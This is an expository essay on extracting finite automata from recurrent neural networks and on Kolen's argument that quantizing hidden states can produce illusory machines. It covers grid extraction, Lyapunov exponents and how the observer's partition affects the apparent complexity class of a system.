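# Are automata extracted from recurrent networks artifacts of the observer's quantization?

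## What does it mean to extract an automaton from a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of real numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also processes a sequence one symbol at a time, but it is always in one of finitely many states and moves between them by a fixed rule. Extracting an automaton means building one that describes a trained network. People do this mostly to make the network easier to understand, since a person can learn almost nothing by looking at its weights, whereas an automaton with four or ten states fits on a page. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022), written some three decades after the first attempts at extraction, gives the same reason, that a finite-state machine is easier to interpret than the black box whose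 behaviour it captures.

Most extraction methods divide the space of possible hidden states into finitely many regions, treat each region as one state of the automaton, and record which region the network moves to on each input symbol. The division is called quantization, and the set of regions is called a partition. Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that the machines these methods return can be illusory. Whether he was right depends on what a state is in a network and in an automaton, and on how the extraction maps network states to automaton states.

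### A network and an automaton side by side

Write x(t) for the input symbol at step t, h(t) for the hidden state after that symbol, and y(t) for the output. A recurrent network is then a pair of functions:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

y(t) = g(h(t))

The function f updates the hidden state, and the readout function g turns a hidden state into an output. Forcada (2002), in *Neural Networks*, uses this scheme for both networks and automata, which differ only in their sets of possible states. An automaton has finitely many states, whereas the state of a network with N hidden neurons, each with an activation between 0 and 1, can be any point in an N-dimensional cube.

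The early extraction work mostly used second-order networks, in which f multiplies hidden activations by inputs:

h_i(t) = σ( Σ_jk W_ijk · h_j(t−1) · x_k(t) )

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The input vector has a 1 in the current symbol's position and 0s elsewhere, so each symbol selects its own matrix of weights. This resembles an automaton's rule, in which the current state and symbol together determine the next state. The researchers reserved one hidden neuron to indicate the network's decision and checked it at the end of the string. The network accepts the string if that neuron's value is near 1 and rejects it if the value is near 0.

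A finite automaton of the accept-or-reject kind consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a transition rule and a label for each state. It accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. The strings it accepts make up its language, and a language that some finite automaton accepts is called regular. One of Forcada's examples is the language of binary strings that do not contain 000. Four states are enough, with q1 as the start:

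| State | Strings that lead there | On 0 | On 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | empty, or ending in 1 | q2 | q1 | accept |
| q2 | ending in exactly one 0 | q3 | q1 | accept |
| q3 | ending in exactly two 0s | q4 | q1 | accept |
| q4 | containing 000 | q4 | q4 | reject |

The descriptions of q1, q2 and q3 apply to strings in which 000 has not yet occurred. The string 0100 takes the machine through q2, q1 and q2 to q3, where it accepts. One more 0 takes it to q4, which it never leaves.

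Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that every finite automaton has an equivalent network, using a construction that gives each combination of state and input symbol its own unit. The converse is false. Blair and Pollack (1995) pointed out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* that recurrent networks can also induce languages that are not regular, and no finite automaton is equivalent to such a network. An extraction procedure that always returns a finite automaton will return one even for these networks.

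### When two hidden states count as one

Two different hidden states can lead the network to give the same outputs for every string of inputs that could follow. Such states are equivalent, and an information-processing state is a class of equivalent hidden states.

A toy network with a single hidden neuron illustrates this. Its state h starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 1. The symbol 0 lowers h by 0.3, but never below 0. The symbol 1 sets h to 1 if it was above 0.2, and to 0 otherwise. (Trained networks have smoother updates; this jump keeps the arithmetic easy.) The readout accepts when h is above 0.2. Three 0s in a row take h from 1 through 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.1, and no later input can raise it, so the network accepts exactly the strings that don't contain 000.

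Its information-processing states are intervals. If h is at most 0.2, the network rejects now and after any further input. If h is above 0.2 and at most 0.5, it accepts now, but a single 0 puts it in the rejecting interval. It takes two 0s to reach that interval if h is between 0.5 and 0.8, and three if h is above 0.8. The hidden space has infinitely many points but only four information-processing states, one for each row of the table.

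The same idea applies to automata, where minimization merges all states that no future input can distinguish. It starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. If some symbol sends two members of a group into different groups, it splits that group, and it repeats this until no group needs splitting. With the four states above, the first split separates q4 from the rest. Then q3 splits off, because a 0 sends it to q4, and then q2, because a 0 sends it to q3. No states merge, so the machine was already minimal. If the machine had separate states for "no symbol yet" and "just read a 1", those two would have merged.

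The minimal machine is also unique, up to the names of its states. Two strings are equivalent under a given input-output behaviour if appending the same continuation to each always gives the same output. An automaton with this behaviour cannot send two inequivalent strings to the same state, because the state determines the output for every continuation. It therefore needs at least one state for each class of equivalent strings. A machine with exactly one state per class is fully determined, because each state's label must be the output for its strings, and the transition on a symbol must lead to the class of the lengthened string. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite automaton has the behaviour.

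If a network's accept-or-reject behaviour is regular, one smallest automaton reproduces it, and that automaton does not depend on how an observer partitions the hidden states. Extraction is an attempt to find that automaton from the hidden states.

### The grid procedure

The best-known method comes from C. Lee Giles and his co-workers. Its standard reference is Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, and the same group describes the steps in a conference paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They hypothesized that during training a network divides its hidden space into fairly well-separated clusters, each corresponding to a state of some automaton. Dividing the space into a grid is a way to find these clusters with little computation.

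1. Cut the range of each hidden neuron into q equal intervals. With N neurons this makes q^N cells. For q = 2 the only question about each neuron is whether its activation is above or below one half.
2. Put the network in its initial hidden state. The cell that contains this vector becomes the start state of the automaton, and the readout of the vector gives the state its label.
3. Feed the network each possible input symbol from there and see which cell the new hidden state falls into. If the search has not met that cell before, make it a new state, label it by the readout, and keep the vector. If it has, record the transition and follow that branch no further.
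4. Do the same from each new state, in the order in which the states turned up (a breadth-first search), until every state has one outgoing transition for each symbol.
5. Minimize the result.

The search must end because the number of cells is finite. It could still be long, since ten neurons with q = 3 give 59,049 cells, but Giles and colleagues report that a network usually reaches far fewer. The usual advice is to start with q = 2 and raise it until the extracted automaton classifies the whole training set correctly.

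The extracted automaton depends heavily on the third step, in which the first vector to reach a cell represents the whole cell. That vector determines the state's label and all its outgoing transitions. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) illustrates this with a network of two hidden neurons and q = 3, so the hidden space is a square of nine cells. The border between the readout's accepting and rejecting regions runs through one of the cells that the search reaches, so that cell contains both accepting and rejecting hidden states. The automaton can give the cell only one label, and it uses the label of the vector that arrived first.

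This is hard to avoid with q = 3. Suppose the readout accepts when the first neuron is above 0.5. The middle interval of that neuron runs from one third to two thirds, so the border between accepting and rejecting states passes through all three cells in the middle column. The hidden states (0.4, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.5), for example, share a cell, although the network rejects at the first and accepts at the second. With q = 2, the grid line would fall on the border.

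The first-vector rule also guarantees a deterministic automaton, with exactly one transition per state and symbol, because the search never tries a second vector from the same cell. Two hidden states in a cell might well move to different cells on the same symbol, but the search would not detect this. The determinism of the extracted automaton is therefore no evidence that the network behaves as if each cell were a single state.

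### What the analyst decides

Turning a trained network into a finished diagram takes three decisions, and the partition is the most visible of them. The main alternative to a grid is clustering. The analyst runs the network on many strings, collects the hidden states, and sorts them into k groups with an algorithm such as k-means. K-means places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The regions then depend on the states the network actually visits, and their number does not grow with the number of neurons, but the analyst still has to choose k. By Jacobsson's count, researchers had used eight different quantization techniques by 2006.

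The analyst next chooses a vector to represent each region. The grid procedure uses the first hidden state the search reaches in that region, so, as Giles and colleagues note, a different branching order can produce a different automaton from the same network. Users of k-means have typically restarted the network from the centre of each cluster, and Blair and Pollack, who kept the grid, used the centres of its cells. A centre does not depend on the search order, but it may be a hidden state that no input string ever produces. A third option is to count the transitions from all the recorded hidden states in a region instead of choosing one representative. These states may lead to different regions for the same input symbol, in which case the analyst either discards the rarer transitions or accepts a probabilistic automaton.

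The readout is the decision people notice least, perhaps because training partly settles it. A network trained to set its output neuron to 1 or 0 does not always reach those values, so someone must choose how close an output has to be to count as either.

The toy network shows how much each of these can affect the extracted automaton. Under the first-vector rule with q = 2, the search starts at h = 1, in the upper cell. The symbol 0 leads to 0.7, which is in the same cell, and the symbol 1 leads back to 1, so the search ends with a one-state automaton that accepts every string. The same thing happens with q = 3, since 0.7 is still in the top cell. With q = 4, the values 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 fall into four different cells, and the search produces the correct automaton.

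With q = 3 and the same partition, we can instead represent each cell by its centre. A 0 then leads from the top centre, about 0.83, to the middle cell, and from the middle centre, 0.5, to the bottom cell. The bottom centre is about 0.17, where the network rejects for good. The extracted automaton has three states and rejects every string containing 00. The same network and partition can therefore yield an automaton that accepts everything or one that is too strict, depending only on which point represents each cell.

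Changing the readout alone can have the same effect. With q = 4 and the first-vector rule, raising the acceptance threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 without changing the update makes the hidden state 0.4 rejecting. The extracted automaton then also rejects strings that end in 00, even when appending a 1 would make them acceptable again.

Minimization only partly protects against a poor choice of grid. If the grid is too fine, several cells will share an information-processing state, and minimization merges them, provided their recorded transitions are right. With q = 20, the toy network occupies five cells because 0.1 and 0 fall in different cells, but the minimal automaton still has four states. If a coarse cell contains hidden states with different futures, however, minimization cannot separate them, because it works on the extracted machine and not on the network.

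### Faithful to the network, or right about the task

An extracted automaton can be evaluated on fidelity or accuracy, and the two can differ. Fidelity is how closely it copies the network, including the network's errors. Accuracy is how well it performs the task the network was trained on.

Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random regular grammar with ten states, which they did not look at, and trained second-order networks with six or ten hidden neurons on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. They then tested the trained networks on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. Every network made some errors, usually on fewer than 1 per cent of the strings. The automaton they extracted was the original grammar, so it made no errors. It therefore did the task better than the network it came from, but it mispredicted that network's output on exactly the strings the network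 got wrong.

One explanation for the network's mistakes is that small errors can build up over a long string. The extraction procedure removes this drift because it restarts from a stored vector whenever it enters a known cell. This helps someone who wants the grammar, but it discards part of the behaviour that someone studying how the network works would want to explain. The usual way of choosing q, by agreement with the training set, further favours machines without these errors. Jacobsson, who argues that fidelity is the right standard for analysing networks, found no study up to 2006 that had tested it separately from accuracy. The two scores would have been hard to tell apart anyway for networks that had nearly mastered their tasks.

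A fidelity score also depends on the test strings. The one-state automaton that accepts every string agrees with the toy network on seven of the eight strings of length three, but on only 504 of the 1,024 strings of length ten, slightly worse than random guessing.

The toy network's update rule is simple enough to work out all the information-processing states by hand, so we can easily tell which extracted machine is right. For a trained network with ten or a hundred neurons, we have no such known answer to check against. The analyst has only the extracted machine and the choices that went into it, and has to work out which features of the machine come from the network and which come from the partition, the representatives and the readout.

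## How does sensitivity to initial conditions produce illusory automata?

The toy network that rejects 000 has four information-processing states, each an interval, and a grid of four cells is enough to find them. Kolen's first argument concerns networks for which no grid is fine enough, because every region, however small, contains hidden states with different futures. The futures differ because these networks are sensitive to initial conditions, which means that nearby hidden states move apart exponentially while staying within a bounded part of the space.

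Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An extracted automaton treats all the hidden states in a region as one state, which is right only if they share an information-processing state, so that no future input can make their outputs differ.
2. In a sensitive network, the hidden states in any region spread out until they cover the attractor, which is the set of states where the network ends up in the long run.
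3. The readout's boundary cuts through the attractor, so the scattered states give different outputs.
4. Therefore no region is a single information-processing state, and a deterministic automaton built on the regions misdescribes the network.

Kolen describes the result as nondeterminism, because the extracted state must eventually split into several trajectories, whatever the input. The network itself is deterministic, and the split appears only because a region's label omits the detail that determines the network's next state.

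The argument also requires that the sensitivity affect the readout, a third step he leaves implicit. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons that do not affect each other. One behaves chaotically. The other is the toy network, and the readout depends on it alone. Any region of this hidden space will spread out along the chaotic neuron's axis, but the outputs are still those of the four-state automaton. If the analyst divides the toy network's axis in the right places, the transitions scatter only across cells with the same future outputs, and minimization merges those cells.

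### A thousand nearby states

It does reach the readout in Kolen's main example, a network with three hidden neurons and no input. The activation function is tanh, which is S-shaped and has values between −1 and 1. The output is A if the first neuron's activation is below zero, and B otherwise. Kolen started the network from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01, which looks like a single point on his plot.

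All 1,000 states give the output A at the start. After one step they all give B, and the ball of states has stretched along one dimension. At step 7 they lie on both sides of the output boundary for the first time. By step 10 they are all on the A side again, though no longer in the shape of a ball. At step 17 they are spreading along a two-dimensional sheet and giving both outputs, and by about step 50 they cover the attractor. The largest distance between any two of them grows exponentially and then levels off because the attractor is bounded.

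An automaton that represents this ball by one state has to give one output for step seven, and that output will be wrong for some of the 1,000 hidden states. Starting with a smaller ball would only delay the error.

### What a finer grid buys

The length of the postponement is easiest to calculate for a map of a single number, which Kolen also uses as an example. The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part of the result. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. We can think of it as an idealized network with one hidden neuron and no input.

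In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the leading digit. Suppose we observe only whether x is below 1/2. This tells us the first binary digit of x, so the outputs over time are the digits of the starting point, one per step. Two different starting points differ in some digit and eventually give different outputs, so every point is a separate information-processing state.

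The distance between two nearby points doubles at each step. If they start 10⁻⁶ apart, after 19 steps they are 2¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ apart, or about 0.52 (0.48 if one of them has wrapped around). So if we know only which cell of a million-cell grid the system started in, we can predict almost nothing about where it is 20 steps later. A grid ten times finer lets us predict about 3.3 (log₂ 10) steps further.

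An automaton that correctly predicts ten consecutive outputs of the doubling map from any starting point needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, and for 20 outputs it needs more than a million. The extra cells only store more digits of the starting point. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many. An analyst could describe the doubling map with either kind of machine, and both would fit a short record of outputs.

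### Three partitions of the same map

If we give up on determinism, we can still ask which sequences of symbols the map can produce. A machine that describes these sequences has one state for each distinct set of possible continuations. The sequences, and therefore the machine, depend on where the analyst cuts the interval.

A single cut at 1/2 divides the interval into a lower half, L, and an upper half, R. Doubling stretches each half over the whole interval, so a point in either half can land in L or R next. The two states therefore allow the same continuations and merge into a one-state machine that permits L or R at every step, like a series of coin tosses.

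Kolen's version has cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, which give cells A, B and C from left to right. Doubling stretches A over A and B. It stretches B over the range from 2/3 to 4/3, which wraps around to cover C and A. It stretches C over B and C. No two cells have the same successors, so this machine has three states.

Suppose instead that there is a single cut at 3/4, with L below it and R above. R means that a point's first two binary digits are both 1. If the next symbol is L, the next point's first two digits are 1 and 0, so the point after that starts with 0, lies below 1/2, and must also be L. The sequence RLR therefore never occurs, and there is no other restriction. This machine also needs three states: one with no restriction pending, one for just after R, and one for just after RL, when the next symbol must be L.

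| Cuts | States | What can follow | Sequences of length ten | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | L or R, always | 1,024 | 1 bit |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 3 | A → A, B; B → A, C; C → B, C | 1,536 | 1 bit |
| 3/4 | 3 | L or R, but only L after RL | 351 | about 0.81 bits |

The last column gives the rate at which the number of possible sequences grows, where 1 bit means that it doubles with each extra symbol. For the cut at 3/4, an allowed sequence can always continue with L, and it can continue with R unless it ends in RL. If f(n) is the number of allowed sequences of length n, this gives

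f(n) = 2f(n−1) − f(n−2) + f(n−3)

The counts are 2, 4, 7, 12, 21 and so on. The ratio of each count to the previous one approaches about 1.755, and log₂ 1.755 is about 0.81.

The map still shifts one new binary digit into the leading position at each step, but the observer with the cut at 3/4 cannot recover all of them. A 1 with 0s on both sides produces the same output as a 0. For example, the point 1/16 moves through 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 to 0 without ever reaching 3/4, so it produces the same endless run of Ls as the point 0. The cut at 1/2 recovers every digit, so it is a generating partition (one whose infinite symbol sequences identify almost every starting state).

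All three machines are exactly right about the sequences that their own cuts produce. The number of states, however, belongs to the map and the cut together, and an analyst who reports "the system has three states" has left out half of the description. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* makes the same point in general form: a change in the granularity of observation can change the number of apparent states. (Kolen's second argument, about a rotating point, extends this from the number of states to the type of machine.)

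The example seems weaker as an argument about trained networks, because a network comes with a readout that restricts the choice of partition. If the readout of the doubling map cuts at 1/2, only the one-state machine describes its outputs, and the other two describe something the analyst added. But although this deterministic automaton correctly specifies which sequences are possible, it doesn't help predict the next output.

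### How the extraction procedure hides the split

The grid procedure of Giles and colleagues does not reveal when hidden states in the same cell diverge, because under the first-vector rule it tests only one vector from each cell.

Applied to the doubling map with a cut at 1/2, it returns a different machine for each of these starting points:

| Start | Points the search visits | Extracted machine | Its first four outputs | Actual outputs |
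|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2 | stays in L | L L L L | L L L R |
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.8 | stays in R | R R R R | R R R L |
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | alternates between L and R | L R L R | L R L L |

Each machine is deterministic and already minimal, but each is wrong at the fourth output. An analyst could not tell this from the diagrams without repeating the extraction from a different initial condition.

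Using more cells would not fix this. Without input, each cell has only one transition out, so the search must eventually return to a cell it has already visited, and the extracted machine ends in a loop. The binary digits of almost every starting point never settle into a repeating pattern, so the machine is wrong in the long run however many cells are used. With 1,000 cells the loop can be up to 1,000 states long, which only makes the machine look like a more impressive discovery.

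The same thing would happen with Kolen's three-neuron network if the analyst divided the state space only at the output boundary. The starting ball lies in region A and moves to region B after one step. The next step either returns it to A or keeps it in B, so the search stops with a two-state machine that either alternates between A and B or stays in B. Neither machine can represent step seven, when the ball gives both outputs. Kolen warns that methods that look for single transitions between regions will not help, because the network eventually spreads nearby states over several regions.

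Counting transitions from many recorded hidden states shows when states in the same region move to different regions. If an analyst samples points evenly from the lower half of the doubling map's interval, half of them move to L and half to R. Treating this as a probabilistic machine gives the coin toss, which has the right statistics, but an analyst who insists on a deterministic machine has to delete one of two equally common transitions. The illusion therefore requires both a sensitive network and a procedure that allows each region only one successor.

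### Measuring sensitivity in a network that reads input

Kolen's network has no input, and he reports no training for it. The networks from which people extract automata do have input, so they are sensitive to initial conditions only if two nearby hidden states move apart even when the network reads the same symbols starting from each. The input can erase small differences between states, as the symbol 1 does in the toy network when it resets every state above 0.2 to exactly 1.

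The standard measure of sensitivity to initial conditions is the maximum Lyapunov exponent (λ). If two hidden states start a tiny distance d apart, their distance after t steps is roughly d·e^(λt), while it stays small. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes λ as the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories diverge. A positive value indicates chaos, and a negative one convergence. Values near zero mark the "edge of chaos", where small differences neither grow nor fade quickly.

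For the doubling map, the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Making the grid ten times finer adds (ln 10)/λ steps of accurate prediction, so the size of the exponent matters as well as its sign. If λ = 0.01, the finer grid adds about 230 steps. Giles and colleagues tested their networks on strings of at most 15 symbols, and at that length a weakly chaotic network would be hard to tell from a stable one.

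Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* how to compute the exponents for a network that reads input. At each step they take the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each hidden neuron on every hidden neuron one step later. They apply these matrices in turn to a set of small perturbations along a real input sequence and average the logarithm of the growth. A network with N neurons has N exponents, one for each independent direction, and the largest determines whether the network is stable. According to the theory they rely on, the exponents are the same for all input sequences from one statistical source but can differ between sources. A network could therefore be stable on one kind of text and chaotic on another.

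A recurrent network can be chaotic even while it receives input. Vogt and colleagues drove an untrained network with random input and found stable, marginal and chaotic behaviour as they increased the size of the recurrent weights. They also note that strong input has long been known to stabilize network behaviour.

### What trained networks do

Laurent and von Brecht (2016) make the most direct comparison of a trained network with and without input in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*. They studied long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which use multiplicative gates to control what the hidden state keeps, and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler variant. Their first example is an LSTM with two hidden units and random weights rounded to whole numbers. With no input, it has a strange attractor, a fractal set on which nearby states diverge. They made 100,000 copies of one starting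 state, perturbed each by at most 10⁻⁷ per component, and found that after 200 steps the copies filled essentially the whole attractor.

Two such trajectories separate strongly after about 50 steps. If the distance is then of order 1, it has grown by an average factor of about 1.4 per step, and a grid ten times finer would keep trajectories that start in the same cell close for roughly seven more steps. A two-unit GRU can have a strange attractor too.

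Laurent and von Brecht then tested an LSTM with 228 hidden units, trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. With all inputs set to zero, two trajectories that started about 10⁻⁷ apart stayed close for a while and then diverged, and neither became periodic. With real words as input, two trajectories that started far apart converged after about 70 steps. This counts against Kolen's second premise, because the same trained network was sensitive to its starting point only when it had no input. The evidence is thin, since it consists of one network and plots of one component of its hidden state.

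Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, found no chaos. They trained an LSTM and a plain recurrent network on *Anna Karenina* and ran about 15,000 trajectories in each of two settings. With zero input, every trajectory of the trained networks went to a single fixed point. When they fed each predicted word back in as the next input, every trajectory ended in a cycle. The LSTM's cycles averaged 3 steps before training and 4,018 steps after 40 passes through the training text.

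Vakilipourtakalou and Mou, whose zero-input result conflicts with that of Laurent and von Brecht, reproduced chaos with certain weights but concluded that it does not occur in realistic settings. That conclusion is too broad, because Laurent and von Brecht's chaotic 228-unit LSTM got its weights from ordinary training on ordinary text. It seems more likely that some trained networks are chaotic without input and others are not.

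Feeding back the predicted word is also a special case. Choosing the most probable word reduces the network's hidden state to one of finitely many symbols, and Vakilipourtakalou and Mou suggest that this may itself cause the network to cycle. They judged periodicity from the words and checked the hidden states for only a few trajectories. Neither of their two settings includes a recognizer that reads strings from outside.

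Vogt and colleagues did use outside input. They trained LSTMs with 512 hidden units to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, using 60 random combinations of two training settings, and measured the exponents on text. Networks with lower error had a maximum exponent closer to zero, approaching it from below. They proposed, but had not verified, that this happens because slow decay lets information about errors travel further back in time during training. The estimates come from 100 steps of input, averaged over ten sequences, so they cannot determine the sign of an exponent very close to zero.

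*Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports a similar value for a different kind of network, whose activity varies continuously. After the network was trained on one task, its largest exponent was zero, so success at a task evidently does not require chaos. Laurent and von Brecht designed a gated network whose state always decays to zero without input. On the Penn Treebank, it did almost as well as an LSTM of the same size, with a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting words) of 106.3 against the LSTM's 105.1.

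*On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) points out that a network designed to converge to a fixed point or a cycle from every start cannot have a positive maximum Lyapunov exponent, so it cannot be chaotic. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) found that the updates of randomly generated networks, which have no such constraint, normally shrink the volume of the hidden space, whereas the network in his 1993 paper scatters nearby states. A map can shrink volume and still be sensitive to initial conditions if it stretches a region in one direction while squeezing it harder in the others, which is how strange attractors arise.

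### Stable networks are not automatically finite automata

If the maximum exponent is negative, small differences die out and Kolen's second premise fails, but the network need not be a finite automaton. The exponent describes only very small differences. A network with the states of an automaton would need to shrink differences within each of several clusters while keeping the clusters apart, and such a network can have a negative exponent. So can a network that forgets everything. And if the exponent is −0.01, a small difference takes about 230 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size, so two hidden states in one cell may still lead to different outputs on strings of ordinary length.

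A network can also have infinitely many information-processing states without chaos. To recognize strings of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, it has to keep a different state for every possible count. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe networks that learn to predict such languages using transient dynamics, the movement of the hidden state before it settles. A finite partition fails on these networks too, because it can't give every count its own state.

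The trained networks with measured exponents mostly predict text, whereas Kolen criticized extraction from small recognizers of formal languages. *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (Pollack, 1991) reports that when such recognizers are trained, a small change in the weights can cause a bifurcation, an abrupt change in the network's long-run behaviour. This is sensitivity to the weights, which a network can have without being sensitive to its hidden state. Still, because of such bifurcations, two recognizers with almost the same weights may differ in whether Kolen's argument applies to them.

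Merrill and Tsilivis extracted faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages. Strong sensitivity at the readout would make faithful extraction difficult on long strings, so these networks probably do not resemble Kolen's example. A fidelity test on short strings could still miss weak sensitivity. A more direct test of Kolen's premise would measure the Lyapunov exponent of a trained recognizer while it reads the strings it was trained to classify.

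## Can the way of observing a system change the class of machine it appears to be?

A Lyapunov exponent can show whether Kolen's first argument applies to a network, but it is irrelevant to his second, which is about a point moving around a circle at constant speed. This motion isn't chaotic, because two such points always stay the same distance apart, yet the class of machine that describes it changes when the observer divides the circle differently. Kolen and Jordan Pollack set out the argument in 1993 in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*. Kolen repeated it in *Fool's Gold*, and in 1995 the two published a longer version, *The Observers' Paradox*.

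### The number of states and the class of machine

The three partitions of the doubling map gave machines with different numbers of states, but all the machines were finite automata. Kolen and Pollack call the number of states a system's complexion, and distinguish it from the system's complexity class, the kind of machine its behaviour requires. An automaton with a million states has far more complexion than one with four, but both are in the same class.

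The classes come from Noam Chomsky's work on grammars in the 1950s. Three of them matter here, and each includes the ones above it in the table. The notation r^n means a run of n r's.

| Class | Machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | Binary strings without 000 |
| Context-free | Finite automaton with a stack | r^n l^n |
| Context-sensitive | Finite automaton with a rewritable tape as long as the input | r^n c^n l^n |

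A stack is a memory that the machine can only add to or remove from at the top. To recognize r^n l^n, the machine adds a marker for each r, removes one for each l, and accepts if none are left over. By then it has used up its record of n, so it can't check a third run against the first. A machine with a tape can check all three runs by going back and crossing off one r, one c and one l on each pass.

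Chomsky argued that finite-state models could not describe English, and cognitive scientists later treated the complexity class of a behaviour as evidence about the mechanism behind it. Hilary Putnam and John Searle claimed that one can read many different computations into the same physical object, but Kolen and Pollack note that neither considered the complexity class of those computations.

### A dot on a wheel

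Imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at it at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. A run of r's followed by a run of l's makes one "sentence".

Suppose the observer takes exactly seven samples per turn. Each half-turn lasts three and a half samples, so one half gets four and the other gets three. The record repeats either rrrrlll or rrrllll, depending on the starting angle. At 6.9 samples per turn, the dot drifts slightly relative to the sampling, so both patterns appear, and one turn in ten gives rrrlll. The full record repeats every ten turns, or 69 samples.

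The two counts never differ by more than one because the dot spends the same time in each half. Kolen notes that each speed gives at most three different sentences, and that a slower wheel gives longer ones. He then pools the sentences of wheels turning at all possible speeds, much as a linguist describes English from the speech of many people. The pooled language is:

r^n l^m, where n and m are at least 1 and differ by at most 1

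This language is context-free. A grammar for it starts with rl, rrl or rll and repeatedly adds an r at the front and an l at the end. No finite automaton recognizes it. With finitely many states, two different counts of r's, i and a larger j, must lead to the same state. The machine has to accept j r's followed by j + 1 l's, so it would also accept i r's followed by j + 1 l's, which is outside the language because the counts differ by at least two.

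Now divide the wheel into equal thirds and label them r, c and l. Seven samples per turn give one run of three and two runs of two, for example rrrccll. Pooling all speeds gives:

r^n c^m l^k, where all three counts are at least 1 and no two differ by more than 1

(Kolen puts the limit at seven sentences per speed. With equal thirds a fixed speed produces at most four, but this makes no difference to the pooled language.)

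Kolen concludes that this language cannot be context-free because it is a finite union of languages that are not. The conclusion is right, but it doesn't follow from that premise. For example, the strings of r's whose length is prime do not form a context-free language, and neither do those whose length is not prime, but their union is the set of all strings of r's, which is a regular language.

A proof can instead use the pumping lemma for context-free languages. Every such language has a length p such that any string in the language with at least p symbols contains two pieces that one can repeat together any number of times without leaving the language. The two pieces lie within a stretch of p symbols and are not both empty.

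Suppose a string consists of p r's, then p c's, then p l's. The two pieces to be repeated lie within a stretch of p symbols, which cannot reach from the r's to the l's, so together they lack at least one of the three symbols. If each piece occurs three times instead of once, the string gains at least two copies of some symbol and none of the missing one. Two counts then differ by at least two, so the new string is outside the language, and the language is not context-free. A machine with a tape can compare the three counts, so the language is context-sensitive.

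The wheels and the sampling rate are the same in both cases, so the class of machine changes only because the circle is divided differently.

### Where the long runs come from

Both of these languages combine sentences from wheels turning at different speeds. At a fixed speed, a wheel with two regions produces at most three sentences, and one with three regions produces at most four. A finite automaton can recognize any finite set of strings. The counts have no upper limit only because Kolen includes ever slower wheels. If the slowest wheel gave runs of at most 100 samples, the two-region language would have 298 sentences and would be regular.

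Every real computer has finite memory too, and people still call a parser context-free because they ignore the limit. The comparison with a wheel holds only up to a point, because the same parser could handle longer sentences by the same rule if it had more memory, whereas a wheel can produce longer ones only by turning at a different speed.

Kolen and Pollack answer the objection with a single system whose rotational speed varies. A fixed rule updates its five variables at each step. Two give the position of a point that slowly circles the origin. A third follows x → 4x(1 − x), a standard chaotic map, and a fourth smooths the third's values. The fifth is the point's rotational speed, which drifts up and down under the fourth's influence. One deterministic system can therefore pass through many speeds. The chaos is used only to vary the speed, and the argument does not depend on nearby states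 moving apart.

With two regions, they recorded r when the first position coordinate was above zero and l otherwise. They plotted the length of each run of r's against the length of the neighbouring run of l's, on axes extending to several hundred. The points lie along the diagonal. They argue that if the language were regular, pumping a long sentence would lengthen one run without the other, producing horizontal or vertical lines of points. With three regions, the points follow a diagonal in three dimensions, which they interpret as a sign of a context-sensitive language.

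A plot like this can suggest a class of machine but can't establish it, because any finite record has a longest run and some finite automaton fits it. Run lengths could be unbounded only if the speed came arbitrarily close to zero.

### Where a sentence ends

The observer also decides how to cut the record into sentences. Kolen and Pollack point out that this choice can change the class even if the regions stay the same. Suppose each sentence continues through the next run of r's and so has the form r^n l^m r^k, with the three counts close together. The pumping argument works here too, so two regions are now enough to produce a language that is not context-free.

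The observer may also leave the record uncut. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young, whose work Kolen and Pollack started from, recorded which side of a single boundary a system was on and looked for the smallest machine that could generate the record. They counted every substring of the record as part of the language. Kolen and Pollack object that this assumption biased the machines Crutchfield and Young found.

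The wheel's record can give languages of different classes, depending on how strings are taken from it. Suppose the number of samples per turn is irrational, so the dot is never sampled at the same angle twice. Cutting the two-region record into sentences gives at most three different strings, which form a regular language. The set of all the record's substrings, however, is not even context-free. If it were, the pumping lemma would guarantee some block of symbols that can occur any number of times in a row. But the dot advances by the same irrational fraction of a turn during each repetition, so eventually it is in the other half when the block should begin again, and the first symbol is wrong.

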